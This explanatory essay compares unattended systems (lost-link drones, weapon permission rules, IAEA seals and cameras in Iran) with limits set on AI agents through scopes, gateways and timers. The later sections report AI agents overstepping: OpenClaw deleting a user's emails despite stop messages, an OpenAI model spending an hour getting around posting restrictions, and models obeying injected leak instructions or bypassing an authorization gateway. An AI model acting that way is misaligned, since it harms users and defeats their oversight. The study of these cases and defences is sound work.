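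People outside the crew also need to know the routine. In a NASA paper on such emergencies, Fern et al. point out that lost-link procedures vary widely between aircraft and missions, and that the United States had not standardised them for its civil airspace. Operators agreed procedures with the aviation regulator case by case. An air traffic controller who sees a drone leave its route therefore can't tell from general rules where it will go next.

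### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

The Fire Scout lost its link in a peacetime test, but in war an enemy tries to break the link and interferes with satellite navigation and sensors. In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli examines what should then happen to a weapon's permissions, the actions its software may take without new human input.

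Oktenli's example is a loitering munition, a small flying weapon that circles until it has a target. Its link drops, its navigation becomes unreliable, and the software correctly withdraws its permission to attack. Then a single clean position reading arrives. If the software restores permission as readily as it withdrew it, the weapon can attack at once, although one good reading is weak evidence that the earlier problem is over. An enemy could influence when the weapon is allowed to fire by switching a jammer on and off. The weapon might also repeatedly lose and regain permission, which Oktenli calls permission flapping.

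The proposal is to withdraw permission immediately when a required condition fails, and to restore it only after good evidence has lasted for some time, an independent source has confirmed that evidence, or an operator has given fresh input. This keeps permission from switching rapidly on and off. A thermostat can do the same for a boiler by turning the heating on at 18°C and off at 20°C, so that small temperature changes don't keep switching it.

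Requiring more evidence makes the weapon less likely to have permission to attack under jamming, but also less likely to have it in good conditions. As a simple model, suppose the weapon checks its evidence once a second, passing 95% of checks in good conditions and wrongly passing 10% under jamming. If it may attack only when it has passed all of the last n checks, it has permission 0.95ⁿ of the time in good conditions and 0.1ⁿ of the time under jamming.

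| Clean checks required in a row | Time with permission, good conditions | Time with permission, under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 77% | 0.001% |
| 30 | 21% | Almost never |

Requiring two clean checks instead of one removes 90% of the wrongly restored permissions with little drawback. Requiring 30 would keep the weapon from firing most of the time, even if nobody was interfering with it. That might be tolerable for a munition near civilians but not for a gun defending a ship from missiles seconds away, so Oktenli wants a different rule for each mission. The model assumes that each check passes or fails independently, but an enemy who knows that the weapon needs five clean seconds can stop jamming for that long. Confirmation from a sensor that the jammer can't affect may therefore help more than a longer wait.

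Oktenli wants designers to list, before the weapon enters service, the evidence that each action requires. Navigating might need only a reliable position, while an attack might also need a confirmed target and a check for protected sites nearby. Lawyers and commanders could then review these conditions in advance, since the software makes decisions too quickly for them to review each one. A restored permission would be tied to the evidence that justified it, so if the target track or the software version changed before the weapon fired, the weapon would have to meet the conditions again. Testers would use bursts of interference to check whether the recovery rule restored permission too soon.

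The military objection is that an enemy who knows about the rule will jam constantly and so disable the force. Oktenli replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that letting a weapon keep its full permissions when its evidence is poor "simply converts uncertainty into permission". The weapon should lose only the permissions that depend on the failed evidence. It could still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return, and could attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

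This is a good argument against leaving all permissions in place, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If most targets need outside confirmation, continuous jamming still protects them, and the enemy has a strong reason to keep it up. A commander who is losing would want to let the weapon attack more kinds of target on its own sensors. The directive doesn't rule this out, because it requires an acceptable level of unintended engagements and explicitly does not require the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Oktenli's essay also reports no tests, so it can't show how much the rule would reduce fighting power.

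Designers could decide which attacks to allow without a link by applying the condition for a submarine commander acting on silence. If a wrong attack does as much harm as a right one does good, an even chance of being right is enough. If it does 20 times as much harm, the chance of being right has to be at least 95%. A system shooting down missiles over open sea may be close to the first case, and a munition above a town is likely to be at or beyond the second. The same jamming could therefore require the munition to stand down but allow the missile defence system to keep firing. A link that is hard to jam reduces the problem, which is why both sides in Ukraine have used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable.

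No treaty yet sets such limits specifically for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

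## Nuclear inspection: seals and cameras left behind between visits

A nuclear plant has to keep working while inspectors are away, unlike a land mine, which can meet a time limit by deactivating itself. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to bombs, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), the agency made 1,983 inspections at 518 facilities in 2009, an average of fewer than four per facility. Between visits it relies on seals, cameras and radiation detectors left in buildings controlled by the state it is inspecting.

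No inspectors are at these plants between visits. Agency staff in Vienna can telephone the operator, but a phone call can't confirm where the plutonium is. Like the fishing skippers, a state is accountable to others only for its records. The other treaty members are the principal for those records, and the agency audits the records.

### Accounts and continuity of knowledge

Each state reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check these reports. Counting shows whether whole items, such as fuel rods, are missing. Weighing and radiation measurements, which are accurate to within a few per cent, can show that somebody has removed part of an item. To catch small thefts spread over a long time, inspectors send samples to a laboratory, where the measurement error is typically below 1%.

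At a large plant, even a small measurement error is too big. Fournier (2016), in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*, gives the capacity of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant as eight tonnes of plutonium a year. If measurements there were consistently wrong by 0.5%, 40 kg a year could disappear without showing up in the accounts, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. Richter, in *Containment and Surveillance*, adds that inspectors can't easily remeasure much of today's material because it sits in shielded pipes or in thick-walled casks that nobody plans to open for decades.

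The agency therefore tries to maintain *continuity of knowledge*, which means that inspectors can still rely on an earlier measurement because the equipment they left behind shows that nobody has moved, opened or replaced the material since. If they measure a cask in March and find its seal intact in September, they can still use the March figure without opening the cask. If the seal has failed and no camera was covering the cask, they can't rely on the March figure for what the cask holds now.

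### One seal, from attachment to verification

The agency's traditional seal is a coin-sized copper and brass cap on a loop of wire. It began as a US Internal Revenue Service seal, and the agency was using it by 1966. Before issuing a seal, staff record its number and the unique markings on its inner surfaces.

An inspector who has just measured a cask passes the wire around the lid's fastening, threads it through the base of the seal and snaps on the cap. Nobody can then lift the lid without disturbing the wire or the seal. Months or years later, an inspector examines the wire and the cask, cuts the wire, fits a new seal and takes the old one to Vienna, where staff compare the markings inside it with those on file. Until then, the agency can't be sure that the seal is the one it issued, so it may discover a substitution only after the inspector has left the country.

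A newer seal removes that delay. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes a seal made of aluminium and polycarbonate that needs no battery and can be attached without tools. The inspector takes three reference photographs when fitting it, and on the next visit uses a special reader to photograph it again and compare the images on the spot. The agency planned to expand its use from 2023 and eventually retire the metal caps. An older seal, COBRA, also allows checks on site. It contains a bundle of optical fibres, and closing the seal cuts some of them at random, so light shone through the bundle makes a pattern unique to that seal.

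All these seals can show that somebody opened a container but not when. An electronic seal sends pulses of light around a fibre loop at short intervals and stores the time and duration of every opening in encrypted memory. Plant staff can then open a container for legitimate work while the inspectors are away, and the inspectors later compare the recorded openings with the work the operator declared.

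A seal is tamper-evident, which means it reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it. Ordinary pliers will cut the wire. A lock would do little against an operator who owns the building and has months alone with the cask, and it could be dangerous if staff had to deal with a leak quickly. The operator can open a sealed cask but will have to explain it afterwards.

The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021, and Wagman puts the number of passive seals, which have no electronics, at more than 17,000. The overall total had hardly changed since 2009, when it was about 28,200. The number of cameras rose from 1,133 in 2009 to more than 1,400 in Fournier's 2016 count.

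With so many seals in use, some will break by accident. Suppose that corrosion and careless forklift drivers break one passive seal in a thousand each year. The agency would then find about 17 seals a year broken this way. If one state also opened a container, inspectors would have to investigate 18 broken seals to find the one that state broke. Richter therefore treats seals and cameras as ways to register anomalies, not diversions. After an anomaly, inspectors have to go back and measure the contents.

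### Cameras and radiation detectors

The agency had about 60 camera systems by early 1976. Most used film, which inspectors sometimes had to develop in their hotel bathtubs. Modern cameras take still pictures at fixed intervals, from one second to ten minutes or more, partly to save battery power.

How often a camera should take pictures depends on how quickly somebody could move the material. If removing a cask takes an hour with a crane, a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes will record the job about six times. If somebody could carry off a small canister in five minutes, the same camera would miss it half the time. Cameras in enrichment plants therefore take pictures more often than those in storage halls.

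A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes produces about 13,000 images in three months, while one that takes a picture every second produces nearly eight million. Software picks out the images that show movement, and inspectors compare those with what the operator reported. Richter found that recording only when the scene changes can cut the number of images by a factor of up to 20.

A camera can show a cask moving but not what is inside it, so the agency also installs radiation detectors. In CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, operators replace fuel several times a day, and about 20 sensors track the fuel from the core to the cooling pond. When spent fuel later leaves the pond for storage, a neutron detector on the cask can run on its battery for eight weeks and record any change in radiation on the way.

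In 2015 the agency developed a monitor for enrichment plants, which raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The monitor measures the amount of uranium-235 in a pipe with a gamma-ray detector and uses pressure and temperature to calculate the total amount of uranium gas. It continuously calculates the enrichment level from these two amounts, so inspectors need fewer samples. The agency first used it in January 2016, at Natanz in Iran.

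The state could try to interfere with this equipment too. The agency puts its newer cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and it covers the enrichment monitor with a special paint for the same purpose. The cameras also protect their data with cryptography. Usually, a device uses a secret key to attach a code to each image. If somebody alters or replaces the image, the code no longer matches, much as hash chains expose changes to a log. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data, which matters to states because the images show the inside of their nuclear plants.

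### What an intact seal proves

An intact, genuine seal shows that nobody has opened that closure since the inspector fitted it. It shows that the material is still there only if the inspector knew what was in the container when sealing it and nobody has taken the contents out by another route, so inspectors examine the whole enclosure as well as the seal. For some containers, they scan the weld that closes the lid with a laser, then scan it again later and compare the two maps.

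Even a perfect seal gives no evidence of material the state never declared. To look for such material, the agency takes environmental samples, which can contain minute traces of uranium or plutonium. It also relies on the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and places, but only in states that apply it.

Seals also have to withstand a skilled opponent. In the 1990s and 2000s, Roger Johnston's vulnerability assessment team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 kinds of seal and found that one practised person with ordinary tools could defeat all of them, usually within minutes, in ways that a routine check would miss. Expensive high-technology seals did not do much better than cheap ones. The team also concluded that small changes to a seal, or to how people used it, would stop many of the attacks, and that inspectors who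 knew what to look for were better at detecting tampering.

Designers reply that a state, unlike a tester, has to beat the surrounding system as well as the seal. Inspectors usually fit a COBRA seal and a metal cap seal, and a camera may cover both. Suppose a state has a 30% chance of getting past each seal unnoticed and a 10% chance of getting past the camera. If these chances are independent, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. But a team good enough to defeat one seal can probably defeat the other, which brings the figure closer to 3%. That is still low, and a single failure would expose the state.

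The reply is convincing for a sealed cask in a storage hall with several layers of monitoring, but weaker for a single seal in a room without a camera. The agency describes the new passive seal as more secure, and its engineers tested prototypes in extreme conditions, but such tests don't show whether the seal would withstand a determined opponent.

### Iran keeps the recordings

In Iran, the first big gap arose because the agency could not see what its cameras had recorded. Under a 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, Iran had accepted more monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement required. This included cameras in the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran responded by abandoning its own commitments step by step. On 23 February 2021, it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring.

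Two days earlier, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had negotiated a stopgap in Tehran. The cameras would keep running for up to three months, but Iran would hold the recordings. Iran said it would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions, and would otherwise erase them. The agency could not see what was happening at the time, but hoped to reconstruct it later. The two sides extended the arrangement by a month, and it lapsed on 24 June.

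In September 2021 Iran let inspectors service the cameras and replace the memory cards. The full cards stayed in Iran, sealed by both sides. Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran* notes that Western powers then dropped a planned resolution rebuking Iran. Part of the record was already missing, because an attack in June had destroyed a camera at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj and Iran did not produce its recording. In the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that November, Grossi described further talks in Tehran as "inconclusive".

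In June 2022 the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors criticised Iran over traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras and the other equipment that it had accepted under the 2015 deal. The cameras required by its ordinary safeguards agreement kept running. The removal made the gap in monitoring the workshops much worse, because nobody was recording there any more. For nearly 16 months before that, cameras had kept running in the workshops, although the agency wasn't allowed to see the recordings.

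The joint seals and the cameras' cryptographic codes might have shown whether anyone had altered the recordings, but they couldn't make Iran hand the recordings over. Iran kept them, whereas Canadian skippers have to give up their hard drives after a trip. Unless withholding recordings carried its own penalty, a state with something to hide could keep them. Iran's refusal was still weak evidence of cheating, because a state with nothing to hide might also keep the recordings to trade for an end to sanctions.

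The agency solves the custody problem at some plants by sending a copy of each image straight to Vienna. But a state that fears attack has reason to object, since a leak could help an enemy choose targets. It might be more willing to leave the recordings with a third country that both sides trust. The joint seals were a weak version of this idea, because neither side could open the cards unnoticed, but the cards were in a country where only one side controlled what happened to them.

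### The strikes of June 2025 and their aftermath

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. That day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant, its fourth, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next morning. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that it stopped inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

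When the strikes began, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons normally use. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from past operating records and information Iran had provided. The Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) says the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, and by November 2026 it had missed about 17 of these checks.

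Inspectors returned for a while. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025, and by mid-November the IAEA (2025) had inspected many of the facilities the strikes hadn't hit. Iran still kept inspectors out of the bombed ones. On 20 November the Board called for information on the uranium stockpile and the centrifuges, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

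Early in 2026, the agency studied commercial satellite images of Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium in a tunnel complex. The images showed regular traffic at the entrance but not what the vehicles were carrying. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and the agency again stopped its inspections.

In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) that the quarter's only inspections were at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Some of the agency's seals and cameras may still be in place elsewhere, but they are of no use until inspectors can check them.

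### Why access stopped

The agency acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but says that the safeguards agreement is still in force, that Iran can't suspend it under any circumstances, and that inspectors are ready to return at short notice. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November the agency also urged Iran to consider "incremental steps". Four Western powers went further in a statement to the Board, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). They cited the agency as saying that no technical or nuclear safety reason kept inspectors out of the damaged plants. That may well be true of radiation and debris, but it leaves out the risk of more air raids like those that one of the four governments had carried out.

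In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency, argued that Iran had not suspended its obligations but was unable to perform them. He pointed out that the agency had stopped work first, for safety reasons. He also cited two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which cover treaties that become impossible to perform and fundamental changes of circumstances. He called the loss of continuity of knowledge "a direct consequence of the unlawful war".

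In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening further attacks. Iran was also worried about leaks, Liechtenstein reports, because the United States had offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Najafi told the Board that month that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV.

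Iran is right that attacks caused the stoppage. According to the IAEA (2025), Grossi told the Board that the June attacks had led to an "inevitable suspension" of inspections. The danger was also real, since the United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in both 2025 and 2026. But inspections were not "impossible" at every site. The June 2025 strikes left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities undamaged, and Iran let inspectors into many of them that autumn. It also admitted them to Bushehr in June and September 2026, although attacks that spring had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

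Iran has also not sent the written report its agreement requires on the bombed plants and their uranium, although it could do so without an inspector visiting. Its best excuse is that an attacker could use the report to choose targets. The agency has had no access to the centrifuge workshops since February 2021, more than four years before the first strike, so the war did not cause the gap in its information on centrifuges.

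The agency had no quick way to penalize any of this, unlike the Royal Navy's offices, which could hold up a captain's wages. When a state's records are missing, the agency can only report that it cannot rule out a diversion, and governments must then agree on a response. The four Western powers waited until September 2026, 15 months after the Board's finding, to propose the next formal step the agency's statute requires. They described the delay as patience, but it also let Iran withhold access for more than a year before facing that step.

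### Why harder inspection can't fill the gap

Suppose the agency knows that a state has 1,000 centrifuges on the day the cameras stop, and that its workshops can make up to 100 a month. Inspectors return after a year and find 1,400. The state could have as many as 2,200 by then, so up to 800 might be hidden. If the gap lasts two years and inspectors still find 1,400, up to 2,000 might be hidden.

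Recounting the 1,400 machines or checking every serial number doesn't reduce that uncertainty, because it concerns machines the inspectors have not seen. The inspectors have no record of how many left the workshop. They could search other places, but a hall full of centrifuges fits in an ordinary-looking building or a tunnel, and Iran no longer applies the Additional Protocol, which would give them wider access. They could ask for production logs and receipts for raw materials, but the state wrote the logs and could have altered them. New cameras would show only what the workshops make from then on.

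Uranium is easier to check, because inspectors already have a figure to compare it with. If Iran presented all 440.9 kg, they could weigh and sample it and close most of the gap in that part of the record. If it presented only 400 kg, the missing 41 kg would be roughly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Iran might say that the bombing had scattered the missing uranium or buried it under rock. That could be true, and inspectors might not be able to disprove it by measuring the rest more accurately.

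A state that wants to clear itself of suspicion can help inspectors a great deal. South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. It later gave inspectors access to its sites, its former weapons staff and years of operating records. The inspectors compared the records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete. The work took about two years and depended on South Africa having kept the records and being willing to show them.

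## AI agents working unattended: limits on scope, spending and time

A person who leaves an AI agent working overnight can decide beforehand what it may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop. The model behind the agent requests an action, ordinary software that engineers call the *harness* carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. The harness can enforce a numerical limit or a deadline exactly, while a model told to follow one usually but not always does.

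Agents may work for minutes or for a day. In one OpenAI example, the user allows an agent 24 hours to book a business trip. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "always-on agents" that each have their own computer and take continuing responsibility for a user's goals, so their work has no planned end.

Users could intervene in the work of most of these agents at any time, but they are asleep or have too many agents to watch. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes a manager agent that delegates work to helpers, checks it, and brings the user only the decisions a person must make. Some people with such a setup may already run hundreds or thousands of agents. An agent can send a question at any hour, but if nobody reads it until morning, the agent has to rely overnight on what the user told it the evening before.

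### What a scope of autonomy contains

OpenAI's *Model Spec* publicly describes how the company's models should behave, and OpenAI trains them to follow it. The October 2025 version requires an agent and its user to agree on a *scope of autonomy* before the agent acts alone. Users decide what goes into the scope, but neither they nor software developers can waive the requirement.

A scope must specify which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects (such as spending money or using data) are acceptable, and when the agent must pause and ask. Sometimes the product sets these terms, as when a programmer turns on an option that lets a coding agent apply its changes directly. For the business trip, the agent proposes terms, including a $4,000 budget, and waits for the user to agree.

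OpenAI wants a semi-structured record of each scope, so that the platform running the agent can enforce it and audit the agent against it. Its example, ScopeOfAutonomy, has fields for the tools allowed, the latest time, the maximum cost, constraints on particular tools, and free-text details. Every scope needs a shutdown timer, and when it runs out, the agent must stop until the user confirms a new scope. The timer works without a message from anyone, like the 1907 rule that an unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour.

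The agent may not leave the scope even if that seems best for the user. Instead, it has to tell the user and ask for a wider scope. Some activities, including hacking, deception and starting sub-agents, are forbidden unless the instructions explicitly allow them.

An agent that delegates must make sure that its sub-agents, and any they start, keep to the same scope and obey later changes, including an order to stop. A spending limit is harder to pass on than a deadline. Three sub-agents that each receive a copy of a $9,000 limit could spend $27,000 between them, so they need to draw on one shared budget. A deadline of 07:00 can be copied safely, but an eight-hour limit would start again with each new sub-agent.

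OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI added a note telling the model not to get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, and a section requiring it to support oversight, correction and shutdown. OpenAI also made controlling side effects a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets this last change but reports an AI model's opinion that it changes nothing in practice.

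The details of the record and the timer come from the 2025 version. OpenAI's notice of the update, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reprints, mentions revised guidance on side effects but does not mention scopes. The notice is only a summary, so some of the details may have changed.

### A price rise at 3 a.m.

Imagine that a school's office manager needs 30 refurbished laptops by Wednesday. At 11 p.m. on Thursday she gives a purchasing agent this scope:

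| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| allowed_tools | Web browser, email, the school's ordering account |
| latest_time | Friday 07:00 |
| max_cost | $9,000 in total, including delivery |
| tool_constraints | Order only from the four approved suppliers. Email only the manager. |
| additional_details | Buy 30 laptops of the listed model, or none. If the total is over the limit, reserve them if that is free, email me and keep looking. |

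The record has no separate fields for goals or for when to pause, so both go in the free text, which is the hardest part for software to check.

Shortly before 3 a.m. the agent finds 30 laptops at $290 each, or $8,700 with free delivery. At the checkout the price has risen to $310 each, or $9,300 in total. The other approved suppliers charge more. The manager might well pay another $300 to get the laptops on time, but the agent is not allowed to assume that.

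The agent also may not use a trick to get around its limits. Buying 29 laptops would cost $8,990, but the scope allows only 30 or none. Two orders of 15 would cost $4,650 each, which is still $9,300 in total. Having a sub-agent place the second order would not help, because the sub-agent is under the same limit.

The supplier will hold the laptops free of charge until noon. The agent reserves them, emails the manager the new price and the time the reservation ends, and keeps searching until 07:00. The manager reads the email at 07:30 and confirms a new scope with a limit of $9,300 and a later deadline. The agent places the order a few minutes later, so the school has lost only four and a half hours. Without the reservation, the laptops might have been sold by morning.

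She could have avoided the delay by telling the agent on Thursday evening that it could go 5% over if no approved supplier was cheaper. This would have been a preloaded rule for an easily foreseen surprise.

Microsoft takes a similar approach in a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. OpenAI's instruction to seek approval is less help when nobody is available to answer, because an agent under strong pressure to finish may treat an unanswered question as an obstacle to get around. OpenAI's internal model did something like this when it spent an hour getting around the restrictions that kept it from posting publicly. Telling a model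 plainly that failure is acceptable might reduce that pressure. However, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

### Limits that do not depend on the model

In the example, only the model's training stopped it from paying $9,300. Training is an imperfect safeguard. When OpenAI issued the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, it said that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own specifications and found compliance gaps of up to 20%, even with each developer's own models as judges. That figure is a rough guide at best, because the models are now old and the tests covered all kinds of behaviour, not only limits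 on agents.

The $9,300 charge would fail on a prepaid card loaded with $9,000, whatever the model's output. Where such a limit is kept matters, because an agent that can run commands on its own computer may be able to edit a budget stored in a file there.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that uses *off-host authorization*. The keys and the policy sit on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, and the gateway there checks each tool call before it runs. When a manager sends the agent an instruction, the manager's software signs it with a secret key. The signature covers the manager's identity, the session, the message, the time, and a random number that works only once. By default the gateway accepts the message only within a 300-second window, so an attacker can't copy it and send it again later.

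The agent must cite the latest verified message each time it requests a tool. The gateway looks up who sent that message and whether the sender's role allows use of the tool. It then checks the file paths, web addresses or recipients in the request, and whether the agent has called the tool too often. A statement on a supplier's web page that the manager has doubled the budget can't change the policy.

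Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks, such as a stranger giving orders to somebody else's agent, and ran each attack five times. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, made a dangerous call in four of the attacks, and two other models did so in five. The gateway blocked all of these calls and took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. Kodathala points out that a policy forbidding a tool is expected to block that tool. The useful result is that the gateway protected every model equally, even though the models differed widely in which attacks they resisted.

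The gateway also blocked leaks when the model had more to read. In another test, Kodathala buried an instruction to leak data in a log of harmless text. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused when the log was about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long, but attempted the leak at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000. The gateway never reads the surrounding text, and it blocked all 12 attempts by the five tested models. This is valuable on a long run, where an agent may also lose its own instructions.

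A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. When Kodathala left two agent programs with their built-in tools for files, commands and the web, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action and never called the gateway. An operator can switch off the built-in tools, or block every network route from the agent's machine except the one to the gateway. The strongest remedy is to store passwords and payment details on the gateway and have it release them only for approved calls, so that an agent that bypasses the gateway cannot pay for anything.

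Calls that are each permitted can together produce a result the user didn't want. The gateway's policy checks roles, the contents of requests and the number of calls, but not total spending. Two $4,650 orders could both pass, so the school would still need the prepaid card or a running total that the agent can't change.

The design also has a built-in shutdown timer, because tool calls work only for a limited time after the last verified message from a person. If the school set that time to one hour, the agent would lose its authority at midnight and could not even reserve the laptops at 3 a.m. If the school allowed eight hours, a malicious web page that the agent read at 4 a.m. could still exploit the manager's authority. The identity check would not prevent this, because the agent really would be acting for her. Only the policy would limit the damage.

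OpenAI instead relies on contact with its own most capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

### Stalled work, half-finished work and automatic approval

Strict limits sometimes block legitimate actions. In a banking test, Kodathala's gateway allowed payments only to known recipients. It stopped all seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including two password changes, but it also stopped a legitimate payment to a new recipient. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models. Neither model had let an attack succeed without the gateway, so in this test the gateway reduced usefulness without reducing the number of successful attacks.

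A flat ban on breaking the limit seems right for now, at least for purchases that are hard to reverse, although there is a reasonable case for letting a good agent make exceptions by weighing the two possible mistakes. Suppose waiting costs an average of $100 if the manager would have approved the purchase, because the laptops might sell out, and buying costs $400 in return fees and trouble if she would not. The agent should then buy if the chance that she would approve is above 80%. An agent that correctly puts that chance at 90% would serve her better by breaking the limit, but one that puts it at 90% when the true figure is 70% would buy when it should have waited. The manager can't tell on Thursday evening which kind of agent she has. Outsiders also have a reason to influence the agent's estimate, since a supplier could fill its page with claims that stock is running out. Users will lose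 more from the ban as agents get better at judging what they want.

A timer can cause harm if it stops an agent between two steps. At 06:58 the agent might find the same laptops for $280 at another approved supplier, cancel its reservation, and run out of time before placing the new order, leaving the school with no reservation and no order. Mars Observer may have been lost in a similar way, when its safe mode cancelled the command to turn its transmitter back on.

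OpenAI asks the agent to plan for an abrupt shutdown before it does anything irreversible. The agent should save the existing state, try a dry run, and write down what it has done and how to undo it. In this case it should have ordered the new laptops before giving up the old ones. An externally enforced deadline needs more care, because a gateway that blocks every call after 07:00 also blocks the call that would restore the reservation. One solution is to block new purchases from 06:45, leaving the last 15 minutes for finishing up and reporting.

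Asking the user more often would prevent some of these problems, but people stop reading requests when there are too many. OpenAI warns that a scope so narrow that the agent needs approval for trivial actions could train users to confirm everything. If a user runs 200 agents and each has three questions by morning, answering all 600 at 30 seconds each would take five hours. A user with only one hour has six seconds per question, which is enough to click "approve" but not to notice that an order is going to the wrong address. Shutdown timers add to the load, because an always-on agent with a daily timer needs 365 renewals a year. If the user renews it out of habit, the timer in effect no longer limits how long the agent runs.

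It is better for an agent to ask only about the few events that most often signal trouble. Cornelißen gives an example from the October 2026 version, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. Most bills then need no attention, and the user has a reason to read a request when one arrives. If a request arrives at night, the bill waits until morning.

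## AI agents that lose an instruction during a long run

A prepaid card always blocks overspending, but an instruction such as "email only the manager" usually exists only in the text that the model reads at each step. On a long run, the harness shortens that text, and the instruction can be lost while the agent keeps working.

### The inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw to tidy her email. The agent ran on a Mac mini, and she could message it from her phone. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails without asking.

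Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts of 23 February and describes the screenshot she published. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she sent three messages telling it to stop. The agent kept running commands, and a comment in one described a plan to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on its list to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini and shut the agent down by hand.

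Accounts of the damage vary. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that a speaker at a trade fair in Barcelona said it had deleted the entire inbox. However, the commands in the screenshot targeted older mail.

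The screenshot shows what the agent did and that Yue's messages failed to stop it. Yue's explanation is that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction as a result. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry attributes this account to her. Checking it would require the summary that OpenClaw wrote, which the screenshot doesn't show. Yue also said that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but hadn't worked out whether she had missed one. A leftover instruction could also have contributed to what the agent did.

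Yue sent the later messages while the deletions were under way, so compaction doesn't explain why they failed. The harness is a more likely cause. Commenters cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* said that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but each of Yue's messages was longer. OpenClaw's release notes (2026) for test version 2026.2.24 list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new phrases that halt the agent. These match two of her three messages word for word. The phrase must still be the whole message, so the third, "Stop don't do anything", might still fail. For those three minutes, Yue could watch the agent but couldn't instruct it from her phone.

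### How a history becomes a summary

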